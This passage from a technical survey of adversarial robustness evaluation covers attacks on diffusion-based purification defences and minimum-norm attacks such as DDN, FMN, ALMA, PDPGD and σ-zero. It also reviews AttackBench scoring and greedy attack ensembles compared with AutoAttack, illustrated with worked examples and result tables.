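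A majority vote changes the defence itself. It makes the first image in the table much safer and the second slightly less safe, and it multiplies the computation by the number of votes. If the attacker can submit the first image ten times and the defence takes a new vote each time, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 6%.

### DiffHammer and DiffBreak

Wang and colleagues also questioned the usual practice of averaging gradients over random draws (EOT). If brightening a pixel fools half of the runs and darkening it fools the other half, the average gradient is zero and the attack leaves the pixel unchanged. DiffHammer estimates which runs share a weakness and gives their gradients more weight. To save time, it combines the gradients at the purifier's output and backpropagates them through only one run.

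DiffHammer left DiffPure with 22.66% accuracy and PGD left it with 36.91%, measured by the worst of ten runs on a WideResNet-70-16 at 8/255 with ten draws. When Kassis and colleagues ran DiffHammer with their corrected gradients, accuracy fell to 10.16%, compared with 17.19% for AutoAttack with the same gradients.

Kassis and colleagues conclude that selecting runs has no benefit once the gradients are correct, and they attribute small differences like this one to chance. But the gap here is 18 of 256 images, more than twice its standard error, so DiffHammer may have a real advantage under the rule it was designed for. It has almost no advantage against a majority vote, where the difference was three images, and it did clearly worse than AutoAttack on GDMP.

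The table collects the main results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Test | Classifier | Draws per gradient | Scoring rule | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 | One run | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 | One run | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-70-16 | 20 | One run | 51.13% |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 10 | Worst of ten | 22.66% |
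| Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 10 | Worst of ten | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 10 | Majority of ten | 39.45% |

Kassis and colleagues also scored DiffPure on one run, using only ten attack iterations, and got 48.05%. One-run estimates have therefore stayed close to 50% since 2023, and most of the later drop to 17.19% comes from the stricter rule.

The "worst of ten" rule is also stricter in these experiments than its name suggests. Both groups ran the defence ten times at every attack iteration and counted any failure as a success for the attacker. Over 100 iterations, an image can face 1,000 random runs. If it fails one run in 500 throughout the attack, it has an 86% chance of being counted as broken, although an attacker who submitted the saved image ten times would succeed only 2% of the time. A fairer test by Kassis and colleagues attacked for 20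 iterations and then ran the defence 20 times on the final image. When any failure counted, DiffPure with the WideResNet-28-10 kept 30.86% accuracy.

The clearest case of a missing gradient is MimicDiffusion, which generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its designers claimed about 92% robust accuracy, but their code ignored the gradient through the guidance, which was the only way an attacker could influence the output. With that gradient restored and 128 draws, a majority vote gave a robust accuracy of 25.78% on one classifier and 27.73% on the other.

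Kassis and colleagues then used a different kind of perturbation to defeat majority voting. Their low-frequency attack adjusts a set of image filters so that neighbouring pixels change together, which makes the changes harder for the purifier to remove. It limits the perturbation by LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal features that is meant to match human judgements of similarity. DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on ImageNet. These results show that DiffPure is vulnerable to subtle changes, but they don't measure its accuracy at 8/255, because the attack isn't restricted to that limit.

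An attack that uses correct gradients can still stop too early. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) used exact gradients to attack purifiers for web-page images that AI agents read. Extending the attack to 180 iterations and adding a restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 percentage points, though with a sample of only 20 pages, the drop could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 30 points.

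### The defenders' replies

Lee and Kim proposed a purifier that cleans the image eight times, adding little noise at first and more later, and combines ten such runs. With a WideResNet-70-16, it had 56.88% accuracy under PGD, but they could attack it only through surrogates. A later attack on DiffPure with the same classifier lowered accuracy five percentage points below the surrogate result, so 56.88% is probably too high.

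Other papers have changed how much the defence depends on randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes most of DiffPure's robustness to its randomness and trains the diffusion model itself on adversarial perturbations. *PurSAMERE* (2026) removes the randomness, so an attacker can reproduce every run exactly. This makes scoring simple, but the published test uses BPDA, the approximation that overestimated DiffPure's robustness by more than 30 points.

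*TARO* (2026) directly addresses the low-frequency attack, which left two standard diffusion purifiers with 0.0% accuracy. TARO is reported to remain substantially more robust, including against examples transferred from one of those purifiers. As with earlier defences, the transfer result is weak evidence of robustness.

Among the results at 8/255 described here, DiffPure's 45.83% on a single run is the highest robust accuracy for purification under an attack more accurate than the surrogate. It is close to the 44.04% that the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues kept under AutoAttack, and far below the RobustBench leader's 73.71%. A vote over more than ten runs might raise DiffPure's 39.45%, since Kassis and colleagues found that larger votes made it more robust.

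Some versions of diffusion purification provide robustness certificates, but according to Kassis and colleagues these cover only small ℓ2 perturbations and require thousands of random runs per image.

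## Faster minimum-norm attacks, from DDN to σ-zero

The Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus c times a loss, and it has to search for a suitable c for every image. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) ran the attack on MNIST and found that the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536. Each value of c needs a new optimisation, so the attack computed about 54,000 gradients per image. Newer attacks adjust the allowed distance or the weight on the loss during a single run, so they don't need this search.

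The results below come from the papers that introduced the attacks, so in each comparison the designers of the newest attack also ran the competing attacks. AttackBench later compared many of these attacks under the same rules.

### DDN: direction from the gradient, length from the label

Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) doesn't penalise the size of the perturbation. It keeps the perturbed image at a set distance ε from the original and changes ε after each step:

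δₖ = εₖ · (δₖ₋₁ + α · g) / ‖δₖ₋₁ + α · g‖₂

Here g is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, scaled to length 1, and α is the step size. The attack makes εₖ 5% larger than εₖ₋₁ if the network still classifies the current image correctly, and 5% smaller if the image is adversarial. It returns the shortest successful perturbation it has found.

The curved boundary from the DeepFool section shows how this works. The score is u² + 2v, the image is (1, 1.5), and the nearest boundary point is 1.69 away. DDN normally starts with ε = 1, but a start at 1.6 keeps the example short. With α fixed at 1 and no pixel limits, the first five steps are:

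| Step | ε | Perturbed image | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.680 | (−0.19, 0.31) | 0.66 | correct |
| 2 | 1.764 | (0.26, −0.10) | −0.13 | wrong |
| 3 | 1.676 | (0.40, −0.06) | 0.03 | correct |
| 4 | 1.760 | (0.36, −0.14) | −0.15 | wrong |
| 5 | 1.672 | (0.41, −0.06) | 0.04 | correct |

By the third step, the perturbation points almost exactly towards the nearest boundary point, at about (0.39, −0.08), which DeepFool missed. The best distance after five steps is 1.760, which is 4% above the minimum. From here the label alternates between wrong and correct, and each pair of steps multiplies ε by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so DDN needs about 30 more steps to reach the minimum.

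Rony and colleagues chose 5% so that 100 steps would be enough for any distance. Reducing 1 by 5% a hundred times gives about 0.006, roughly the smallest change that an 8-bit image can represent.

The table shows their results for 1,000 images per dataset, with 100 steps for DDN:

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Median ℓ2 distance | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 1.412 | 54,007 |
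| MNIST | DDN | 100% | 1.451 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.145 | 36,009 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 100% | 0.133 | 100 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.398 | 21,309 |
| ImageNet | DDN | 99.6% | 0.323 | 100 |
| ImageNet | DeepFool | 98.5% | 0.266 | 41 |

Each gradient takes two queries. DDN took less than ten minutes on the 1,000 ImageNet images, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took more than 35 hours. Running DDN for ten times as many steps reduced its median perturbation norms by only about 1%.

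On ImageNet, DeepFool had a lower median perturbation length than DDN, even when DDN ran for 1,000 steps. Rony and colleagues emphasise the mean, where DDN with 1,000 steps was slightly better (0.362 against 0.380). DDN may have been at a disadvantage because it rounded the image to whole brightness levels at every step, which is a severe restriction when a perturbation of length 0.3 is spread over 268,203 values.

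DDN was also fast enough for adversarial training. On MNIST, a network trained on adversarial examples it generated kept 87.2% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, compared with 67.3% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because Mądry's network had been trained for ℓ∞ robustness. A later attack, FMN, showed that the 67.3% was also too high. Its median distance on that network was 1.23, so at most about half the images can still be classified correctly at 1.5.

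### FMN: four norms and an estimate of the distance

DDN works only for ℓ2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ with an attack called FMN. DDN always rescales the perturbation to norm ε, whereas FMN changes it only if its norm exceeds ε. Constant rescaling restricts the search for a good direction, which is a particular problem for sparse perturbations.

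FMN doesn't need a starting value for ε either. Until it finds an adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary with the formula for linear classifiers:

εₖ = ‖δₖ₋₁‖ₚ + L / ‖∇L‖ₛ

where L is the lead of the true class's logit over the next highest, and s marks the dual norm. In the example above, this gives 4/2.83 = 1.41 at the first step. Once FMN has found an adversarial example, it raises and lowers ε by a percentage, as DDN does, but the percentage shrinks to almost zero by the end. This reduces the oscillation around the boundary. *HO-FMN* (2024), a later study of how to tune the attack, describes a version that starts with no limit on ε so that it can explore freely.

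After each gradient step, FMN brings the perturbation back within the limit. Under ℓ∞ it clips each value, as PGD does. Under ℓ2 it scales the whole perturbation down, and under ℓ0 it keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero. The ℓ1 case needs a short calculation, explained below.

Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with FAB, DDN, the Carlini–Wagner attack and the 2019 boundary-following attack by Brendel and colleagues. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, Brendel's attack was the strongest competitor under every norm:

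| Norm | Median distance, FMN | Median distance, Brendel | Forward passes, FMN | Forward passes, Brendel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (values changed) | 8 | 8 | 48 | 497 |
| ℓ1 | 3.04 | 3.75 | 48 | 674 |
| ℓ2 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 28 | 22 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.032 | 0.032 | 22 | 20 |

The last two columns give the average number of forward passes needed to get within 10% of the final distance. FMN's clearest advantage is under ℓ0 and ℓ1.

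These medians use the best of 10 to 16 runs per image, with different settings or starting points, so they required much more computation than single runs would. With the same settings for all images, the ℓ0 median rose to 11 for FMN and 28 for Brendel's attack. With these shared settings, DDN was slightly better than FMN under ℓ2 (0.66 against 0.67). FMN also did worse than DDN on one MNIST network trained for certified robustness, which Pintor and colleagues attribute to noisy gradients and flat regions around the images.

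On ImageNet, they report success rates only at fixed budgets, comparing FMN with PGD at 1,000 queries. On a ResNet-18 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, FMN succeeded on 65.8% of images and PGD on 61.7%. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.0004, the rates were 55.2% and 51.0%. That ℓ∞ budget is a tenth of a brightness level, so an ordinary image file could not store those perturbations.

### ALMA: a weight that changes at every step

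DDN and FMN rely on being able to shrink a perturbation to a given size, which is easy for ℓp norms but not for every measure of distance. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, returned to the weighted sum of Carlini and Wagner but adjusted the weight during the run. Their attack, ALMA, minimises

D(x + δ, x) + P(d)

where D is any differentiable distance and d is the logit lead of the true class, divided by the same gap as in AutoAttack's DLR loss. The penalty P rises with d, and its slope at d = 0 is a number μ, which acts as the weight. At each step, ALMA computes the slope of P at the current d and moves μ part of the way towards it.

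The penalty curves upwards, so its slope is greater than μ when the predicted label is correct (d > 0) and smaller when it is wrong (d < 0). With μ = 1 and the initial settings, the slope is 2.13 at d = 0.5 and 0.44 at d = −0.5. In a 1,000-step run, each ALMA update sets μ to 90% of its old value plus 10% of the slope, so μ becomes 1.11 in the first case and 0.94 in the second. μ therefore rises until the attack succeeds, then falls, which gives the distance more influence.

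Without averaging, μ would jump straight to the new slope and swing too widely. On one MNIST image, the final perturbation had length 2.13 without averaging and 1.71 with it. A second parameter makes the penalty steeper every ten steps if the attack has found no adversarial example and is making little progress.

These are the ℓ2 results on CIFAR-10, averaged over one ordinary and two adversarially trained networks:

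| Attack | Success rate | Median distance | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.40 | 156,160 |
| FAB | 100% | 0.41 | 12,001 |
| DDN | 100% | 0.42 | 2,000 |
| FMN | 99.83% | 0.40 | 2,000 |
| ALMA | 100% | 0.38 | 2,000 |

The differences in distance are small. ALMA's main strength was reliability. On MNIST it succeeded on every image against all four networks, including a certifiably trained one on which the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded only 3% of the time.

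ALMA did less well under ℓ1, where its median distance on ImageNet was 12.10, compared with 7.58 for FMN. Rony and colleagues note that FMN failed on about 6% of the images, while ALMA never failed. But they define the median as the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%, so FMN's median already accounts for its failures. FMN therefore gives a much better estimate of the middle of the robustness–perturbation curve, while ALMA gives a better estimate of its far end.

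ALMA can also use distances designed to reflect human vision. One is CIEDE2000, a standard measure of colour difference, on which differences below 1 are generally invisible. ALMA's median CIEDE2000 distance on ImageNet was 0.63, compared with 1.39 for a Carlini–Wagner attack adapted to the same measure.

### PDPGD: a gradient step and a shrinking step

In *PDPGD*, Matyasko and Chau (2021) also adjust the weight on misclassification during the run. They describe the search as a game in which one player chooses the perturbation and the other sets this weight. The second player raises the weight while the classifier's label is correct and lowers it after the attack succeeds.

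The two players use different versions of the goal. The first minimises a smooth loss because it needs a gradient, while the second uses the actual label because it only needs to check whether the attack has succeeded.

The norm itself can still cause trouble, as ℓ∞ did for Carlini and Wagner, so PDPGD leaves it out of the gradient. It first takes a step v that lowers the loss, then replaces v with the vector u that minimises

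λ‖u‖ + ½‖u − v‖₂²

This is called a proximal step. It looks for a vector that is smaller in the chosen norm but still close to v, and λ sets how strongly size counts. For the common norms the answer has a simple formula. With v = (0.5, 0.1, −0.3), the results are:

| Norm | Setting | Result | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | λ = 0.2 | (0.33, 0.07, −0.20) | all values shrink by the same factor |
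| ℓ∞ | λ = 0.2 | (0.3, 0.1, −0.3) | only the largest value shrinks |
| ℓ1 | λ = 0.2 | (0.3, 0, −0.1) | every value moves 0.2 towards zero, or to zero |
| ℓ0 | λ = 0.02 | (0.5, 0, −0.3) | values below √(2λ) = 0.2 become zero |

Matyasko and Chau tested four norms on three datasets, and PDPGD gave the lowest average robust accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations, with PGD slightly better under ℓ∞ on a reduced version of ImageNet. They report average distances over successful attacks instead of medians and success rates. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average ℓ2 distance was 0.202 for PDPGD, 0.206 for FAB and 0.211 for DDN.

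PDPGD used far more computation than DDN in this comparison. It ran 500 steps from each of 100 random starts, or about 100,000 queries per image, while DDN had a single run of 1,000 steps. On CIFAR-10, PDPGD took 10,054 seconds per network to attack the 1,000 test images, and DDN took 165 seconds. With ten starts, PDPGD still reached 0.204 but took seven times as long as DDN. The experiment doesn't show which attack is better when both use the same amount of computation.

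### Changing as few pixels as possible

Sparse perturbations change only a few pixels, sometimes by a lot. The ℓ0 norm, which counts the changed pixels, has no useful gradient because the count stays the same when a pixel's change shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2. It drops by one only when the change reaches exactly zero. Finding the smallest set of pixels that can be changed to cause a misclassification is also NP-hard, so no known method solves the problem efficiently in every case.

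FMN and PDPGD avoid using the gradient of the ℓ0 count by setting small changes to zero after each step. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, PDPGD needed to change an average of 2.9 pixels, while the best earlier ℓ0 attack in the comparison needed 4.0 and the 2015 saliency map attack needed 21.3.

Schönherr and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth function, so the attack can minimise it with gradients. A simple function of this kind adds up

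v² / (v² + σ)

over all the changes v, where σ is a small constant. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The function is nearly flat for large changes and steep for small ones, so minimising it removes small changes without shrinking the large ones much. The ℓ1 norm, by contrast, penalises a change of 0.5 fifty times as heavily as one of 0.01.

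Smoothing leaves many changes that are tiny but not zero. The σ-zero attack therefore also sets changes below a threshold to zero, adjusting the threshold during the run. A higher threshold makes the perturbation sparser but leaves less freedom to reduce the loss.

Schönherr and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, against both ordinary and robust networks. They report that it succeeded more often, changed fewer pixels and was more efficient than all competing sparse attacks, without time-consuming tuning.

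### Staying within an ℓ1 budget and the pixel limits

The ℓ1 norm also favours sparse perturbations and is easier to optimise than ℓ0. However, enforcing the ℓ1 budget and the pixel limits one after the other wastes part of the budget.

Suppose the image is (0.9, 0.5, 0.5), the budget is 0.6 and a gradient step produces the changes (0.6, 0.4, 0.2). The closest perturbation within the budget is (0.4, 0.2, 0), obtained by subtracting 0.2 from each change. But the first pixel can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches 1, so clipping gives (0.1, 0.2, 0), which uses only half the budget.

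The exact method enforces both limits together. It subtracts the same amount from the size of every change, then clips the results to the pixel limits. A simple one-dimensional search finds the amount that makes the total fit the budget. Here that amount is 0.05, which gives (0.1, 0.35, 0.15) and uses the full 0.6. Croce and Hein introduced this projection in an ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD.

### Do ℓ1 attacks need large changes?

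For a linear classifier, the shortest ℓ1 perturbation puts the whole change on one pixel. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much real attacks depend on such concentrated changes. They kept the ℓ1 budget but also capped the change to each colour value in three attacks: ℓ1 Auto-PGD, FMN and SLIDE (a variant of PGD that updates only the values with the largest gradients).

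The experiments ran three attacks on six combinations of dataset and ordinary network, for 18 cases in total. In each case, the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's original success rate was no higher than 32 brightness levels, and it was sometimes as low as two. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success rate, while the largest change fell by about 80%.

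The attack has to apply the cap during the search. When Shirian and colleagues ran FMN without a cap and clipped its perturbations to 16 levels afterwards, its success rate on a CIFAR-10 network was 3.8%. When FMN applied the cap from the start, the rate was about 92%, because it could make up for the change lost to the cap by altering other pixels.

However, the budgets were probably larger than many images required, since Auto-PGD and FMN broke more than 90% of the images in every CIFAR case without the cap. In the linear example with weights 3 and 4, changing both pixels equally takes an ℓ1 length of 2.86, compared with 2.5 for changing one, so a budget of 3 would allow either. The study therefore shows that ℓ1 attacks can succeed at these budgets without large changes, but the shortest perturbations may still be concentrated in a few pixels.

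Some of the results also reveal weak attacks. On a vision transformer for ImageNet, Auto-PGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32 levels. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped attack must have missed many adversarial examples. On another ImageNet network, using five runs instead of one reduced a similar gap from 4 percentage points to 2.

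Adversarially trained networks gave mixed results. Auto-PGD with a cap of 32 levels could still attack a network trained for ℓ1 robustness with little loss of success. For two networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, every cap tested reduced Auto-PGD's success by more than 5%. A plausible explanation is that these networks had learned to resist small changes spread over the whole image.

### The Boundary Attack: distances from labels alone

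All the attacks above need gradients, but the Boundary Attack, by Brendel and colleagues, is decision-based, meaning that it needs only the predicted label. Their 2019 attack is a different method that uses gradients to follow the boundary.

The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, however far it is from the original. At each step it draws a random change and tries to move the image closer to the original. It keeps the new image if the network still misclassifies it and discards the change otherwise. The image gradually moves along the decision boundary, closer to the original.

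Random proposals are slow to find a direction that one gradient could supply. Matyasko and Chau note that gradient-based attacks should almost always be more precise, unless a defence obfuscates its gradients.

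## Measuring the attacks: AttackBench and ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

AttackBench compares attacks on the same networks and images, with the same limit on computation, instead of relying on tests run by each attack's designers. Cinà and colleagues used it to test 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from the designers' code and six software libraries. A later project combined the best minimum-norm attacks into ensembles and compared the ensembles with AutoAttack.

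### One query budget for every attack

AttackBench allows each attack at most 2,000 queries per image and puts a wrapper around the network to count the forward and backward passes. Once the attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the program keeps running but makes no further progress. The wrapper also saves the closest adversarial example found. This corrects a common error in which an attack returns its last image instead of its best one, so the same code may give worse results without the wrapper.

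AttackBench runs PGD and other fixed-budget attacks at ten values of ε for each image to find the smallest distance at which each attack succeeds. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has a range that contains the smallest successful value, then narrows that range. Each run gets only about 100 steps.

Cinà and colleagues left the code and settings of every attack unchanged. They used five networks for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The limit of 2,000 queries favours fast attacks over slow ones such as Carlini–Wagner.

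### The optimality score

For each image, AttackBench takes the smallest distance that any of the attacks found. These distances give the lowest robustness–perturbation curve that the tested attacks can produce together. The optimality score measures how close a single attack comes to this curve:

score = ( ρ(0) · ε₀ − A ) / ( ρ(0) · ε₀ − A* )

Here ρ(0) is the accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's curve between 0 and ε₀, and A* is the area under the best curve. An attack that never succeeds has an area of ρ(0) · ε₀ and scores 0, while one that matches the best distance on every image scores 1.

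Suppose the network classifies four images correctly, so ρ(0) is 1. The best distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the attack being scored finds 1, 2, 4 and 5. The best curve reaches zero at 4, so ε₀ is 4. The area A* is the average of the best distances, 2.5. For A, the distance of 5 counts only as 4, because the area stops at ε₀, which gives (1 + 2 + 4 + 4)/4 = 2.75. The score is

(4 − 2.75) / (4 − 2.5) = 1.25 / 1.5 ≈ 0.83

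The attack loses points only for the third image. Even a complete failure on the fourth would not have lowered its score, because the best distance for that image already equals ε₀.

The score also depends heavily on the most robust image. If the test included a fifth image on which both the attack and its best competitor needed a distance of 40, ε₀ would rise to 40 and the same attack would score 0.99. An attack that scores 0.99 on one network may therefore make errors as large as an attack that scores 0.83 on another.

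### The leading attacks

The table shows the two best attacks under each norm on CIFAR-10, using the best implementation of each and counting variants of an attack as one. The scores are averages over the five networks, except the ℓ∞ scores, which come from a separate test that attacked one image at a time.

| Norm | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, about 93% | Auto-PGD, 90.9% |
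| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | Auto-PGD, 92.9% |
| ℓ∞ | Auto-PGD, 98.5% | Iterated gradient sign method, 95.1% |

Auto-PGD did well even though AttackBench had to split the attack's budget over ten values of ε. Under ℓ0, σ-zero performed far better than every other attack, which supports its designers' claims. Some of AttackBench's developers had helped design σ-zero, FMN, DDN and ALMA, so they were not neutral. However, they published the benchmark and its results for others to check.

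An attack's score can vary greatly between networks, which an average does not show. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, ALMA scored 98.9% under ℓ2 and the original FAB code scored 96.8%. On the network with obfuscated gradients, on which DeepFool had failed, ALMA scored 37.6% and FAB 1.4%, while Auto-PGD scored 92.8%. FAB still found adversarial examples for 93.6% of the images, but its perturbations were far too large. A tester who relied on ALMA or FAB alone would have estimated the first network's robustness well but greatly overestimated the second's.

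### One attack in several libraries

Two programs that carry the name of the same attack can give very different results. These are average scores over the five CIFAR-10 networks:

| Attack | Better implementation | Worse implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, ℓ1 | 90.9% (original code) | about 26% (ART) |
| FMN, ℓ2 | 90.8% (Adversarial Library) | 53.9% (Foolbox) |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 81.8% (Adversarial Library) | 64.8% (TorchAttacks) |

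Foolbox's version of FMN matched the original code on all five networks under ℓ1, but checking a library under one norm doesn't show that it works under another.

Cinà and colleagues report five programming errors, including ones in TorchAttacks' DeepFool, Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN, and Foolbox's version of the boundary-following attack by Brendel and colleagues. Foolbox's version of Brendel's attack succeeded on only 5.4% of images in AttackBench's ℓ2 test of the undefended network, and it computed no gradients. Cinà and colleagues warn that faulty implementations may have inflated published robustness results.

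Some of AttackBench's scores for failed attacks don't fit the definition. On the undefended network, the TorchAttacks version of ℓ2 Auto-PGD made one forward pass per image and no backward pass. Its recorded success rate was 5.2%, which must come from images the network already misclassified. By the formula this attack should score 0, but AttackBench lists it at 66.2%. ART's version of DeepFool scored lower, at 47.9%, although it succeeded on 78.1% of images. The leading attacks succeeded on nearly every image, so the problem probably doesn't affect their ranking, but low and middling scores need to be read together with the success rate.

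### AutoAE: an ensemble for one budget

A tester can't tell from a ranking of single attacks which ones to combine, because the two strongest may break the same images. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) introduced AutoAE, a program that chooses the combination. It starts with an empty ensemble. At each step it tries every attack in a pool at several iteration counts, and adds the attack and count that break the most additional images per iteration.

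Suppose there are 100 images and three candidates:

| Candidate | Iterations | Images broken | Gain per iteration at first | New images after A | Gain per iteration after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | – | – |
| B | 250 | 50 | 0.20 | 25 | 0.10 |
| C | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 12 | 0.12 |

AutoAE picks A first. It then picks C, although B breaks far more images on its own, because, for the same amount of computation, C breaks more of the images that A missed.

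This step-by-step choice is called greedy, and it can miss the best combination. Liu and colleagues prove that the greedy ensemble still reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest success rate possible with the same number of iterations. The proof relies on the fact that adding an attack to a large ensemble never breaks more new images than adding it to a smaller ensemble contained in the large one. The guarantee is loose. If the best ensemble broke 60% of the images, the greedy one would be guaranteed to break only 38%. The guarantee also covers only the network and images used to build the ensemble.

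Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 and one for ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5, each from 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and a single adversarially trained network. They limited each ensemble to 1,000 iterations in total, far fewer than AutoAttack runs on an image when it fails to find an adversarial example. They ran both ensembles unchanged on 45 leading networks from RobustBench, some trained on other datasets.

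In all but one case, the new ensembles gave a robust accuracy no higher than AutoAttack and an earlier automatic method did. In 29 cases the result was lower than any known before. The improvements were small, however. On the ten leading CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞, AutoAE's robust accuracy was 0.01 to 0.09 percentage points below AutoAttack's, or one to nine images out of 10,000. The experiment shows that an ensemble that needs much less computation can match AutoAttack on ordinary adversarially trained networks. It also suggests that other gradient attacks can improve only slightly on AutoAttack's figures for those networks.

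AutoAE counts only whether an attack succeeds within a fixed ε, so its result is still a single point on the robustness–perturbation curve.

### The attack frontier

Scionis and colleagues extended the greedy method to whole curves in July 2026. They object that AutoAttack does not show how far its result is from the best one known, or let users trade accuracy against computation.

They use "attack frontier" for the best curve a pool of attacks can produce, and measure the distance to it with AttackBench's optimality score. Their pool contains the minimum-norm attacks FMN, DDN, ALMA, PDPGD and σ-zero, as well as PDGD, a relative of PDPGD for ℓ2, and a new version of Auto-PGD. Each attack runs once untargeted and once towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. Attacks that can start from random points get five further runs. A run lasts 500 steps, or 1,000 queries.

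The program records the best distance every ten queries, so it can evaluate any combination of shortened runs without attacking the networks again. At each step, it greedily adds or extends whichever run raises the average optimality score most per extra query. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. The larger ensembles contain the smaller ones, so a tester can start with 4,000 queries and continue later.

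This is how the largest ensemble for each norm divides its 12,000 queries:

| Norm | Queries per attack |
|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 8,500, PDPGD 3,200, FMN 300 |
| ℓ1 | Auto-PGD 9,000, PDPGD 2,700, FMN 300 |
| ℓ2 | PDGD 6,100, ALMA 3,000, Auto-PGD 2,900 |
| ℓ∞ | Auto-PGD 7,500, PDPGD 3,500, FMN 1,000 |

DDN, the leading ℓ2 attack in AttackBench, gets no queries, probably because the other attacks found perturbations at least as short on most of the images where DDN did well. ALMA gets a quarter of the ℓ2 query budget despite its poor results on some networks in AttackBench, because an attack that fails in an ensemble only wastes the queries it uses.

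### A minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD

The original Auto-PGD needs a separate run for every ε. The new version searches for a small perturbation in a single run, setting an initial ε and adjusting it as it runs, much as FMN does.

The step size grows and shrinks in proportion to ε. Auto-PGD's checkpoints remain, but when the attack halves its step size it now returns to the closest adversarial example instead of the point with the highest loss. The ℓ1 version keeps the original's exact projection.

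### The comparison with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues used 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per network. They built the ensembles on 17 networks and tested them on the other 13. The average scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the choice of attacks carried over to new networks of a similar kind.

The table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out networks. The reference ε is the usual budget for each norm and dataset, such as 8/255 for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

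| | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average optimality score, AutoAttack | 97.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Average optimality score, ensembles | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Ensemble at least as good over the whole curve | 13 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Ensemble at least as good at the reference ε | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| Average difference in robust accuracy at the reference ε | 0.6 points lower | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |

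A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The case for the ensembles is clearest under ℓ2, where they perform better by both measures. Even the 4,000-query version matched or beat AutoAttack at the reference ε on all 13 networks. On one ImageNet network, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the largest ensemble.

Under ℓ∞, the norm that most published defences use, AutoAttack is still slightly better at the reference ε, where four of the ensembles' five good results are ties. AutoAttack also used less computation, at most 6,691 queries per image on these networks, because it stops attacking an image as soon as it succeeds. However, the ensembles' 12,000 queries produce the whole curve, while AutoAttack needs a new run for every ε.

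The whole-curve results depend on an approximation. AutoAttack doesn't return minimum distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per network and joined the results with straight lines. A robustness–perturbation curve usually flattens towards its end, because only a few very robust images remain. There, a straight line between two points lies above the real curve and makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. Where the curve bends the other way, the line makes AutoAttack look stronger. The average difference in the ℓ∞ scores is only about 0.3 percentage points, so interpolation could have caused some or all of it. The ℓ2 result is safer because the direct comparison at the reference ε needs no interpolation and supports the same conclusion.

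The choice of score also helps the ensembles. The greedy program selected their attacks to maximise the optimality score, whereas Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to find misclassifications at one given ε.

### Rankings that change with ε

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the networks by accuracy under AutoAttack at each of ten budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places between budgets. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places.

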